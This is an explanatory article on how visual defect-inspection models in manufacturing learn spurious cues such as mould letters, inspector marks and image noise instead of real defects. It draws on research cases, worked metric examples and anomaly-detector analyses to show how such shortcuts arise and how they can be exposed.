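# Correcting bias in visual defect-inspection models for manufacturing: spurious cues and expert review

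## What does an automated visual inspection system do, and what counts as bias in it?

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to decide whether a manufactured part meets its specification. Factories use it on castings, machined components, polished surfaces and semiconductor wafers. The software is now often a neural network, a program that learns by fitting millions of numerical weights to example images, so engineers do not have to specify what a crack looks like. If the defective parts in those images happen to share an incidental feature, such as a letter left by the mould, a pen mark or the noise of one camera, the network can learn that feature along with the defect or in place of it. It then scores well as long as the feature accompanies the defects, but can begin to pass defective parts once the feature changes.

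### From mould to decision

In sand casting, foundry workers pour molten metal into a cavity in packed sand and break the sand away once the metal has set. In die casting, a machine injects the metal under high pressure into a reusable mould made of two hardened steel dies. *PatchFlow* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that manufacturers mostly use die casting for long production runs because the dies are expensive and each further part is cheap. In both processes, the part takes on the shape of the cavity wall, including any letters and numbers the foundry put there to trace a casting back to its mould.

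Molten metal holds more dissolved gas than solid metal, so bubbles form as the part cools. Foundry engineers call the small ones pinholes and the larger ones blowholes. Cracks can open when the metal contracts while it is still hot and weak. Surface marks include scratches, abrasions, blisters and the streaks left where metal flowed badly in the die.

Whether any of these is a defect depends on the specification, since a flaw within tolerance is no reason to scrap a part. In *An Interactive Explanatory AI System for Industrial Quality Control*, Müller, März and colleagues (2022) worked with 7,348 images of cast parts, some with a blowhole at the inner rim or abrasions at the outer one. Their system suggests whether the flaws in an image are tolerable, and a domain expert (someone who knows the part, the process and its defects, such as a foundry engineer or inspector) accepts or overrules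 the suggestion.

A camera records only the surface of a part. *Multiclass Defect Classification from Legacy Foundry Data* (2026) notes that finding pores and inclusions inside the metal calls for X-ray, computed tomography or ultrasound, and that dust and heat make it hard to get stable images in a foundry. Human inspectors' eyes tire, so they can usually review images only for a set time before a compulsory break, according to *Automated Defect Recognition of Castings defects using Neural Networks* (2022).

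*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a system that inspects fuel-injector needles in series production at Bosch in India. The same sequence of steps applies to castings. A motor turns each needle in steps of 20 degrees while two cameras photograph it, producing 36 images per part. One network outlines possible flaws around the seat, where the needle seals, and a second classifies images of the shaft to find needles that are bent or out of line. The system then applies ten fixed rules, which the engineers took from existing quality standards, to determine which of the seat flaws matter. For instance, it ignores specks of up to 8 by 8 pixels and tolerates one small mark on the sealing line but not two.

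Krishnaraj and Chopade tested the system with and without these rules on 380 needles, of which 104 were defective. When any single detection was enough to reject a part, the system caught all 104 but also rejected 159 of the 276 good needles (57.6%). With the rules, it still caught all 104 but rejected only 30 good needles (10.9%), although the networks and their outputs were the same. The accept-or-reject decision therefore depends on the lighting, cameras, models and rules together, so a fault in the decision may not come from the model.

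### What each kind of error costs

An inspection system can err by passing a defective part (a missed defect, or false negative) or by flagging a good part as defective (a false reject, or false positive).

In early 2026 Hyundai recalled 4,555 Kona cars in the United States because their front steering knuckles, the castings that carry the front wheels, might crack under load and cause a loss of steering. The company's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V069* (2026), estimates that about 6% of the cars have the defect and attributes it to contamination of a mould cavity after routine maintenance. Dealers have to inspect all 4,555 cars to find perhaps 270 defective ones. Hyundai knew of no crashes or injuries. The filing does not mention automated inspection, so the case is evidence about the consequences of a bad casting and not about any model.

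A false reject costs less, and the factory bears the cost itself, in rework, extra inspection or delay. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) suggests treating a false accept as at least 20 times as costly as a false reject for safety-critical components, and 5 to 10 times as costly for high-volume consumer goods. Those ratios are for approving whole production processes, so they are only a rough guide for single parts.

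### Two kinds of model

A defect classifier learns from labelled images of both good and defective parts. In *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) studied one from an industrial quality-control project, trained on 139 images of a casting without defects and 141 with defects, mostly pinholes. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. In this kind of classifier, the label marks the whole image as good or defective without locating the defect, so any feature that separates the two sets of images will reduce the error.

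Some models are trained on more detailed labels. The first of Bosch's two networks learned from images in which people had outlined each flaw. This ties the training more closely to the defect but takes a lot of labour.

An anomaly detector trains only on images of good parts and scores how far a new image departs from them. *PatchFlow* uses a network already trained on a large collection of general photographs to turn each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, called its features. A second network learns to transform the features of good patches so that they follow a standard bell curve. In a new image, patches that land far from the centre of that curve get high scores, and the highest patch score becomes the image's score. Other anomaly detectors store features from good parts in a memory bank and measure the distance from each new patch to its nearest match there.

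Training a detector only on good parts is attractive because defective parts are scarce. Even Bosch's collection of 2,621 images of defects had only 27 examples of one flaw, compared with 1,099 of another. Zhang and colleagues, working with a casting plant of the carmaker Stellantis, trained their detector on 78 images of good valve bodies. They then tested it on images of 34 good ones and 36 on which they had placed nails to stand in for defects. It missed 3 of the 36 and rejected none of the good parts. However, a loose nail is more conspicuous than a pinhole, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would find real flaws.

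### Training, validation and test images

Developers divide their images into three sets. The training images determine the model's weights. The validation images guide choices such as when to stop training and which version to keep. Developers set the test images aside until those choices are final, because a score on images that influenced the model would overstate its performance. Krishnaraj and Chopade used a common ratio, 80:10:10, which gave the seat network 2,099 training, 261 validation and 261 test images. They also split the images by part, so that no needle appeared in more than one set. Two photographs of the same part are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set, a correct answer on the other is little evidence that the model works on new parts. The 380 needles in the final trial were in none of the three sets.

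Such a split guards against memorised parts but not against an incidental feature found throughout the collection. A random division spreads that feature evenly over all three sets, so using it raises the model's test score.

### The basic measures

Take the defective part as the "positive" case, as Krishnaraj and Chopade do. Every inspected part is then a true positive (TP, defective and rejected), a false negative (FN, defective and passed), a false positive (FP, good and rejected) or a true negative (TN, good and passed). The usual measures follow from these counts:

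- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of defective parts that the system catches.
- False negative rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share it misses, which equals 1 − recall.
- False reject rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of good parts that it rejects.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of rejected parts that really are defective.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single figure that is high only when both of its ingredients are.

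Suppose a foundry inspects 10,000 castings, 1% of them defective, with a system that has 95% recall and a false reject rate of 2%.

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Five defective castings leave the plant. Of the 293 rejected castings, only 95 are defective, a precision of about 32%, so an operator checking the reject bin will find about two good parts for every bad one. F1 is about 0.48. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 98%, lower than the 99% the system would reach by passing every casting without inspection. If a missed defect costs 20 times as much as a false reject, the five misses cost as much as 100 false rejects, about half the number the foundry actually has. The misses cost more in total than the false rejects only when the ratio exceeds 40.

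Precision also depends on how common defects are, so a figure from a trial can be misleading when applied to a production line. In the Bosch trial, 27% of the needles were defective, and 104 of the 134 rejections (78%) were correct. On a line where 1% of parts are defective, the same recall and false reject rate would give a precision of between 8% and 9%.

All these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which the system rejects a part. A lower threshold catches more defects but also rejects more good parts. *Multiclass Defect Classification from Legacy Foundry Data* tests models that predict defects from process records, such as temperatures, rather than from images. At thresholds that let no defective part through in testing, the best combination of models could exempt only 14.1% of parts from manual inspection.

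The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking. Zhang and colleagues report 99.28% on MVTec AD, a public benchmark of industrial images. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a factory has to pick one threshold, and the AUROC does not measure how many defects get through at that threshold.

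The choice of positive class and the unit of counting can also mislead a reader of published results. Zhang and colleagues treat "good" as positive, so their three "false positives" are missed defects. Their accuracy is 95.7%, but their recall for defects is 33 out of 36, or 92%. Bosch's seat network found only 37% of the individual flaws marked in its test images, yet the full system caught every defective needle, because a flaw hidden by glare from one angle can show up from another and one correct detection is enough. That perfect score is still uncertain, since a system that misses 2.8% of defective parts would have no misses in a trial of 104 defective parts about one time in twenty.

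### Bias and spurious cues

In this field, "bias" means that a model relies systematically on a spurious cue, not that it treats groups of people unfairly, as the word often means in discussions of AI. A spurious cue is an image feature that correlates with the label in the collected data but is not the defect and does not cause it. Researchers also call reliance on such cues shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. Müller and colleagues use the phrase "right for the wrong reasons". A related term is target leakage, which Posada-Moreno and colleagues apply to training data containing information about the label that will not be available in use.

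The mould number in the Hyundai recall is a real example of such a mark. Hyundai's *Front Steering Knuckle Inspection (Recall 295)* (2026) tells dealers to find the suspect knuckles by looking for a lot code of 15 October 2025 and then for the mould number M1. The number is an excellent guide for sorting that lot, but contamination weakened the metal, and the supplier repaired the mould on 16 October. A classifier trained on photographs of that lot and of sound knuckles from other moulds could separate them by reading "M1". It would then reject sound parts from the repaired mould and pass weak ones whenever contamination affected a different mould.

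The basic measures cannot reveal this. In the worked example above, suppose 95 of the 100 defective castings and 198 of the 9,900 good ones carry a certain mould letter. A system that rejected every casting with the letter and ignored the metal would produce exactly the same table. It would miss all five defective castings without the letter, so its recall on that group would be zero.

Some errors are not bias in this sense. A model that misses faint pinholes because it was trained on too few of them is weak, and more examples may fix it. Features outside the defect can also be legitimate. The Bosch rules correctly consider where on the needle a mark lies, because the specification sets different limits for different regions. Telling legitimate features from spurious ones requires knowledge of the part, which pixel values alone do not provide. The casting classifier that Posada-Moreno and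 colleagues examined relied partly on differences between moulds, even though its test accuracy was 100%.

Reviewers who look for such cues mostly work with heatmaps and concepts. A heatmap shows which regions of one image contributed most to the model's output. If the bright area lies on a mould letter and not on the pinhole, the reviewer has reason to be suspicious. A concept is a recurring visual pattern, such as pinholes or a mould letter, that the model responds to across many images. Reviewers usually see it as a set of example patches with a score for how much it affects the model's decisions.

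## How can a model learn an incidental mark instead of the defect?

The clearest foundry case is the casting classifier that Posada-Moreno and colleagues studied with Deevio, a German company. The dataset had 280 photographs of the front and back of one type of part, about half of them showing defective castings. The trained network classified every test image correctly.

The researchers then applied SPACE, their method for extracting concepts, to find which visual patterns pushed the network towards the answer "defective". Two runs produced seven and eight concepts, which showed pinholes, a yellow line from an edge of the part, or letters on its back. Each concept's importance score is the share of defective images in which a shift towards the concept, inside the network, raises the output for "defective". Random patches would average 0.5. One concept in each run had no statistically significant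 effect, and the others scored from 0.71 to 1.0. Pinholes were among the two top-scoring concepts in both runs, so the network had learned something about the real defect, but the line and the letters also affected its output. The researchers learned from the domain expert that the defective castings had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different identifying letters.

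An importance score measures how consistently a concept shifts the model's output in one direction, but not by how much. The paper gives no results for good castings from the second mould or defective ones from the first, so the number of errors these cues would have caused is unknown. It predicts that biases of this kind will lead to poor performance on unseen data. It also reports that mitigation "was possible" after the discovery, but doesn't describe the changes or test their effect.

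### Why the test images could not reveal the error

Suppose for simplicity that mould A made all the good castings in the foundry's collection and mould B made all the defective ones. Either mould can produce a good or a defective part, so there are four possible groups. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, defines groups this way, combining the label with the incidental attribute. The collection contained only two of the four, so however the developers divided it, the test set could not include a good casting from mould B or a defective one from mould A. A classifier that responded only to pinholes and one that responded only to the mould would both have scored 100%, and no calculation on those 280 images could have distinguished them.

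In symbols, let y = 1 for a defective casting and s = 1 for a casting from mould B. In the collected data,

P(y = 1 | s = 1) = 1 and P(y = 1 | s = 0) = 0,

so the mould predicts the label perfectly. On a production line where both moulds make defects at the same rate,

P(y = 1 | s = 1) = P(y = 1 | s = 0) = P(y = 1),

and the mould predicts nothing. Test accuracy estimates how often the model is right on images like the collected ones. It is a fair estimate of performance in the factory only if the relation between s and y stays the same. If mould B really does produce more defects, its letters remain weakly informative, but they still do not show which of its castings are bad.

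Real collections usually include a few exceptions, but these may not expose or prevent the shortcut. Suppose 3 of the 280 images had shown defective castings from mould A, and the developers had set aside a random fifth of the images for testing. There is about an even chance that all three would have been in the training set, where the network could have memorised them, and none in the test set. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe both problems in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlation as the training set, so accuracy stays high throughout development, and a network can overfit a handful of exceptions while still relying on the shortcut.

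The investigators of the original Clever Hans dealt with this problem by removing the cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse could not answer when it could not see the questioner's face. The foundry could do the equivalent by photographing castings from the two missing groups. Anomaly detectors need similar scrutiny because they can depend on incidental properties such as image noise. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that ordinary validation typically misses this dependence, so it goes unnoticed until after deployment.

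Posada-Moreno and colleagues call the mould cue a case of target leakage, a term for label information that will be missing in use. The term fits a pen mark exactly, because an inspector draws the mark after finding the defect, so a new casting does not have one when it reaches the camera. It applies slightly more loosely to a mould letter, which is still visible on the production line but no longer indicates whether the part is defective. A model that depends on pen marks will pass defective parts, while one that depends on mould letters will do so for one mould and reject good parts from the other.

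### A model that responds only to the mould

As an extreme example of how large these errors could be, suppose a model ignores pinholes and rejects every casting from mould B. The factory then makes 1,000 new castings, half from each mould, and 2% from each mould are defective.

| | Defective | Good | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mould A | 10 | 490 | Passes all 500 |
| Mould B | 10 | 490 | Rejects all 500 |

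The model catches 10 of the 20 defective castings and rejects 490 of the 980 good ones. Its recall and false reject rate are both 50%. Its precision is 2%, the same as the defect rate, so the castings it rejects are no more likely to be defective than the ones it passes. Tossing a coin for each casting would do equally well on average, even though this model would have been 100% accurate on the original test images.

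More generally, if a share m of the new castings comes from mould B and defects are equally common in both moulds, recall and the false reject rate both equal m. At m = 0.5, the staff would soon notice that the model was rejecting half the output. The problem is more dangerous at m = 0, after the factory has retired mould B, because the model then rejects nothing and misses every defect, and the inspection records look like those of a line that makes no bad parts. Only an independent check of the passed castings would expose the problem.

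The real classifier also used pinholes, so it might do better than this, depending on how strongly each cue affects the output.

### Why training favours the easier cue

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the image. They trained models on artificial datasets in which the two properties varied separately. The models tended to over-rely on a more available feature even when a less available one predicted the label better.

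In castings, a mould letter has the same shape, size and position every time. Pinholes vary in all three, and one 10 pixels across would cover only about 0.01% of one of the foundry's 900 by 900 pixel images. The pinholes were therefore no easier to learn than the letter, and they were no more predictive, because the letter was perfectly predictive in the collected data.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shah and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of small images so that a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 always came with a truck. Either half was enough to give the right answer. The trained networks depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their predictions. Larger networks and several standard methods for improving robustness gave the same result. The 2026 work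 also reports that networks can use the vehicles, which suggests that not using them is a strong tendency rather than a fixed limit.

A model with only two inputs shows how an easy cue can dominate even when the model learns both cues. The first input is +1 for a casting with pinholes and −1 for one without. The second is +2 for mould B and −2 for mould A, where the larger size represents a more conspicuous signal. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and rejects the casting if the total is positive. Both weights start at zero. At each step, the usual training rule changes each weight in proportion to its input and to the remaining error.

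In the collected data the inputs are always (1, 2) for a defective casting and (−1, −2) for a good one. The mould weight therefore grows twice as fast as the pinhole weight and stays twice as large. If the weights after training are k and 2k, the scores are:

- Defective, mould B: k × 1 + 2k × 2 = 5k. The model correctly rejects it, and the mould supplies 4k of the score.
- Good, mould A: −5k. The model correctly passes it.
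- Defective, mould A: k × 1 + 2k × (−2) = −3k. The model passes it.
- Good, mould B: k × (−1) + 2k × 2 = 3k. The model rejects it.

This model has learned that pinholes count towards a defect, but on new castings like these it makes the same decisions as a model that responds only to the mould. It would reject a casting from mould A only if the pinhole signal were more than four times as strong as in training. Longer training would not help, because the weights keep the same ratio and almost stop changing once the remaining error is small. Both weights are positive, so both cues would get an importance score of 1.0 under the method Posada-Moreno and colleagues used. Their scores could therefore have come from a classifier that depended mostly on pinholes or from one that depended mostly on the mould.

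*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified neural network. Early in training, the part of the network that responds to the spurious cue grows faster than the part that responds to the real feature if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the real feature, and α is the share of training images in which the cue agrees with the label. In the foundry's collection α was 1, so the mould cue only had to be stronger than the real feature to have an advantage. If the cue agreed with the label in 90% of images, it would have to be 1.25 times as strong as the real feature. At 50% it would have no advantage, however strong it was. Adding exceptions to the training data therefore weakens a cue gradually, and a stronger cue needs more exceptions.

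The number of images also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between a rule's complexity and the errors it leaves. With little data, a model learns a simple rule even if it is spurious. With more data, it learns a complex rule if that rule removes enough errors. The paper's tests on partly synthetic data followed this pattern. The foundry's collection of 280 images was small, but more photographs of the same kind would not have helped. Predicting defects from the mould left no errors in the collected data, so a more complex rule based on the pinholes could not improve on it. The paper also identifies the opposite case, in which limiting the data keeps a network from learning complex, unreliable cues.

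A preference for simple features is not always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes, on images of handwritten digits with a spurious pixel added. When the pixel was faint, standard stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more even rates, because it concentrated on the digit, which was the dominant signal. As the pixel became brighter, Muon did better. The best choice of optimiser thus depends on whether the cue or the defect is easier to see, which the developers may not know in advance.

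### How incidental cues enter the images

A cue becomes spurious because of how a factory collects and photographs its parts. Staff can photograph hundreds of good castings in an afternoon, but they may need months to gather as many defective ones, perhaps from another line, batch or storage bin. Anything that differs between the two sources then correlates with the label. The evidence is much stronger for some ways this can happen than for others.

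| Route | How the cue can come to match the label | Evidence from manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Mould | Good and defective castings come from different moulds | The foundry classifier used this cue |
| Machine setting | Good and defective runs take place at different speeds | Tests on press-sensor data measured a loss |
| Part identity | One part supplies mostly good or mostly defective images | A gearbox dataset has this imbalance, and its creators suspect reliance on it |
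| Inspector's mark | Inspectors circle defects before the photograph | A patent application warns of it |
| Camera session or lighting | Staff photograph good and defective parts at different times | Plausible only |
| Batch or serial number | One bad batch supplies most of the defective parts | Plausible only |
| Tray or background | Rejected parts lie in a different tray | Plausible only |
| Repair | Grinding or welding marks appear mainly on one class | Plausible only |
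| Near-duplicate images | Pictures of one part end up in both training and test sets | Audits have found duplicates, though not in casting images |

The strongest measurement of this effect comes from sensor curves rather than images. In *Right on Time* (2024), Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues recorded a high-speed press making metal parts at speeds such as 80 and 225 strokes per minute. The speed does not affect the quality of the parts, but it changes the friction and forces that the sensors record. When the good and defective runs in the training data had different speeds, the network learned the speed. On test data without that link, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on good and defective runs) was 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. A network trained and tested on runs at a single speed reached 0.95. Part of that gap may have another cause, since runs at one speed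 are also easier to compare. The 0.66 is an average over five trainings of the network, whose results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

For images, the best evidence on part identity comes from remanufacturing, the restoration of worn products to like-new condition. Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025) photographed 46 parts from two car gearboxes and cut the pictures into 15,588 small images for *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*. The dataset is well balanced overall, with 8,334 acceptable and 7,254 unacceptable images, but most parts supplied mostly one class. A network can therefore often get the right answer by recognising the part and ignoring its wear.

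With a random split, all the fully trained models had an average F1 above 96%. When Bauer and colleagues tested models on categories of component absent from the training set, the averages fell to between 63% and 71%. They suggest that the models may have relied on features of the component, which would cause errors on images whose class differs from the usual one for that part. However, new components also have unfamiliar shapes and kinds of wear, so the drop does not show how much of the original score came from recognising parts.

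*Machine Learning Device, Inspection Device And Machine Learning Method* (Namiki, 2019), a patent application from the Japanese automation company Fanuc, proposes using inspectors' marks to save labelling work. An inspector circles a defect on the part itself, a camera photographs the part, and software labels any image that contains a mark as defective. The application warns that a network trained on these images is likely to learn the mark and then misjudge unmarked parts, but it does not measure this effect.

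Namiki suggests cropping the image to the area inside the mark, replacing the marked pixels with surrounding colours, or drawing the mark in paint that shows only under ultraviolet light. The first two remedies could create a new cue. The software would crop or retouch only the defective images, so close framing or traces of retouching would appear only in images labelled defective. The ultraviolet method avoids this because the training photographs of both good and defective parts are taken in visible light and left unaltered.

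Lighting and camera sessions are plausible sources of bias, but there is little evidence from manufacturing. *Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0* (Posada-Moreno, Müller and colleagues, 2023) mentions different lighting for each class and specific markers as possible problems in textile inspection, but reports no case of either. Delzer and Bender cite a medical case in which a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers specific to each hospital, because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. A manufacturer that photographed its defective parts at one plant and its good ones at another would create the same conditions.

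A shared session does not always help a model, though. *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026) compares data splits that kept each acquisition unit in one set with splits that allowed units to appear in several, and sharing units did not raise average performance. An incidental feature of a session is useful to a network only if it correlates with the label or helps the network recognise particular items.

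Batches and serial numbers could work in the same way as moulds. Posada-Moreno and colleagues give a part's serial number and its background as hypothetical cues. A reject tray of a different colour would be one such background. Repairs could also mislead a model. If a foundry grinds out a flaw and photographs the casting again as good, the grinding marks become a sign of a good part, but if it photographs only castings whose repairs failed, the marks become a sign of a defective one.

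Near-duplicate images cause a related problem, because they let a network recognise individual parts from the training set. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, reduces each image to a 64-bit fingerprint and groups images whose fingerprints differ from that of a central image by at most 6 bits. Under a random split, 75% of the test images had a member of the same group in the training set. Assigning each whole group to one set reduced this to zero. Test sets can also contain exact copies of training images. *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* (Tolani, 2026) reports that 92 semiconductor wafer maps appeared in both the training and test sets supplied with a public dataset.

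The usual precaution, as in the Bosch study, is to split the images by physical part. *Automatic weld seam segmentation for industrial quality control* (2026) keeps all the original images of a weld, and any altered copies, in the same set. Splitting by part would not have solved the foundry's problem, because different castings from the same mould carry the same letters. Splitting by mould would not have worked either. Each mould supplied only one class, so a training set from one mould would have contained only good castings or only defective ones. The foundry needed new images that showed both good and defective castings from the same mould.

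## Do detectors trained only on good parts avoid the problem?

An anomaly detector is trained without images labelled "defective", so it cannot learn to associate mould B with defects, as the foundry's classifier did. This advantage is limited because the detector gives a high score to anything unlike its examples of good parts, whether the difference is a crack, an unfamiliar letter or a change in image noise. People must still choose the good parts, set the threshold and test the result, and a spurious cue can enter at any of these steps.

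### The mould letter again

Suppose the foundry trains a detector on its good castings, all from mould A. As in *PatchFlow*, each casting's score is its highest patch score. Say that ordinary variation between good castings gives a score of 2, a pinhole gives 5 and an unfamiliar letter gives 9. The test images show good castings from mould A, which score 2, and defective castings from mould B, which score 9. The AUROC is 100%, and a threshold of 5.5, halfway between the two scores, makes no errors.

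| New casting | Highest patch score | Decision at 5.5 | Decision at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, mould A | 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Defective, mould A | 5 | Pass (missed defect) | Reject |
| Good, mould B | 9 | Reject (false reject) | Reject (false reject) |
| Defective, mould B | 9 | Reject | Reject |

At a threshold of 5.5, the detector makes the same decisions as a classifier that responds only to the mould, although its training set contained no defective castings. The labels influenced it through the test images and the threshold. A pen mark could have the same effect as the mould if inspectors had marked the defective test parts.

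This is easier to fix than in a classifier, though. Once the foundry adds good castings from mould B to the training set, the letter becomes familiar and stops raising the score. The foundry would still want defective castings from both moulds for testing, but would not need them for training.

### How two detectors measure the distance from good parts

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, researchers in Berlin looked for a different weakness, one that does not depend on labels. The figures here come from the 2024 preprint. The work has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work.

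They built a simple detector called D2Neighbors, which compares a new image with stored images of good parts pixel by pixel. If x is the new image and u₁ to u_N are the stored ones, its score is

o(x) = −(1/γ) ln[(1/N) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)].

The squared distance ‖x − uⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. The rest of the formula is a soft minimum, an average in which the closest stored images count most, and γ controls how strongly they dominate. With γ = 1 and squared distances of 10, 12 and 20 to three stored images, the score is about 11. The nearest image accounts for 88% of it and the second for 12%. The researchers chose a softer setting, in which the equivalent of about a quarter of the stored images shared the weight.

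PatchCore, a widely used detector with a memory bank, compares the features of patches instead of pixels. It takes them from two neighbouring layers in the middle of a pretrained network. Its score for an image is the largest distance between any patch and that patch's nearest match in the memory bank:

o(x) = maxₖ minⱼ ‖φₖ(x) − uⱼ‖.

Here φₖ(x) stands for the features of patch k, and each uⱼ is now an entry in the memory bank. Because the score is a maximum over patches, a small defect can determine it even if everything else looks normal. The entries don't include location, so a patch that would be normal elsewhere on the part also gets a low score.

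### Splitting a score into pixels and frequencies

To find out what D2Neighbors was responding to, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the inputs. It first divides the score among the stored images in proportion to their weights in the soft minimum. It then divides each image's share among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences, which produces a heatmap.

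A heatmap cannot separate a broad stain from fine noise at the same spot, so the researchers also measured how much each frequency contributed to the score. They used the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. Converting an image to frequencies and back leaves it unchanged, so the researchers could add this step without altering the detector's score.

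Two pixels are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a new image differs from a stored one by 3 at the first pixel and 1 at the second, for a squared distance of 9 + 1 = 10. The differences (3, 1) are the sum of a broad change (2, 2) and a fine change (1, −1). Multiplying each pixel's total difference by its broad or fine part gives the contributions:

| | Broad change | Fine change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
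| Pixel 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 9 |
| Pixel 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The researchers applied this analysis to five of the 15 product categories in MVTec AD: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Most of the score came from pixels on the real defect, but a noticeable part came from the background and other irrelevant areas. The defects appeared mainly in the middle frequencies. In the high frequencies, D2Neighbors responded to features that are usually not defects: bottle rims, print on capsules, specks on pills, wood grain and single toothbrush hairs.

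### Why cleaner images hid defects

Because the detector relied on fine detail, a harmless change to the images might disrupt it. The researchers had shrunk the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels with nearest-neighbour resizing, a fast method that keeps some pixels and discards the rest. From an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels it keeps about one in 21, which leaves jagged edges and speckle. To simulate an upgrade after deployment, they switched the test images to a better method with antialiasing, which blends neighbouring pixels before shrinking, but left the detectors' examples of good parts unchanged.

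D2Neighbors missed 26% of defective parts, up from 4%. Its average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and PatchCore's fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The researchers then added a layer that blurred every image before it reached the detector, in both training and use, and repeated the test.

| F1 score | D2Neighbors: old resizing | New resizing | New resizing, with blur | PatchCore: old resizing | New resizing | New resizing, with blur |
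|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Capsule | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Pill | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Toothbrush | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Wood | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Better images led to more missed defects because noise had been adding to every score, and the threshold allowed for it. For example, a good part might have a squared distance of 100 from the stored images, of which 20 comes from ordinary variation, 40 from noise in the new image and 40 from noise in the stored ones. A defect adds 30, so defective parts score 130, and a threshold of 115 separates the two groups. If better resizing removes the noise from new images, good parts score 60 and defective parts score 90. Both scores are below 115, so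 the detector passes the defective parts too.

In this example the defect is just as visible as before, and lowering the threshold to 75 would solve the problem. A factory that changes its cameras or software should recalibrate the threshold anyway. But a new threshold cannot help if the detector no longer registers the defect. The researchers suggest this may explain PatchCore's poor result on toothbrushes, where the defects include thin, bent hairs. Smoothing may have weakened these hairs so much that they no longer affected the network's features. Toothbrushes account for most of the drop in PatchCore's average F1. Over the other four categories, its F1 fell only from 0.93 to 0.91.

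A detector's performance also depends on how it adds up differences. When the researchers replaced squared differences with absolute ones, which give more relative weight to small differences spread over the whole image, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.74. For capsules, photographed on a rough surface, it fell from 0.91 to 0.45. With fourth powers, which emphasise large local differences, the average fell less, from 0.91 to 0.83.

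The blur layer spreads each pixel over 11 by 11 pixels, which removes most of the fine detail. It also raised the scores on the original images, to 0.94 for D2Neighbors and 0.97 for PatchCore. The blur worked because the defects in these five categories were mostly larger than the noise, which may not be true of defects in castings. A pinhole 10 pixels across in one of the foundry's 900-pixel images would be about 2.5 pixels across after the image is shrunk to 224 pixels, and this much blur could erase it.

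The experiment does not show how common this weakness is. The researchers chose the five categories because D2Neighbors had an F1 above 0.9 on them, and they used software to simulate one kind of change. New lighting or a new camera would alter the images in other ways. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on adapting detectors to such changes, notes that PatchCore and similar methods assume the images they inspect will resemble their training images, and that this assumption routinely fails in factories.

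### Is the design or the data to blame?

The researchers attribute the problem more to the design of the detectors than to the images. A classifier trained on both good and defective parts can learn what to ignore. If noise is equally common in both, using it does not reduce the error, so training tends to give it little weight. D2Neighbors sees only good parts in training, so it cannot learn this way. It counts every pixel difference equally, and more photographs of good wood would not make it treat grain as less important than a hole. The blur layer is a hand-designed way to make grain count less.

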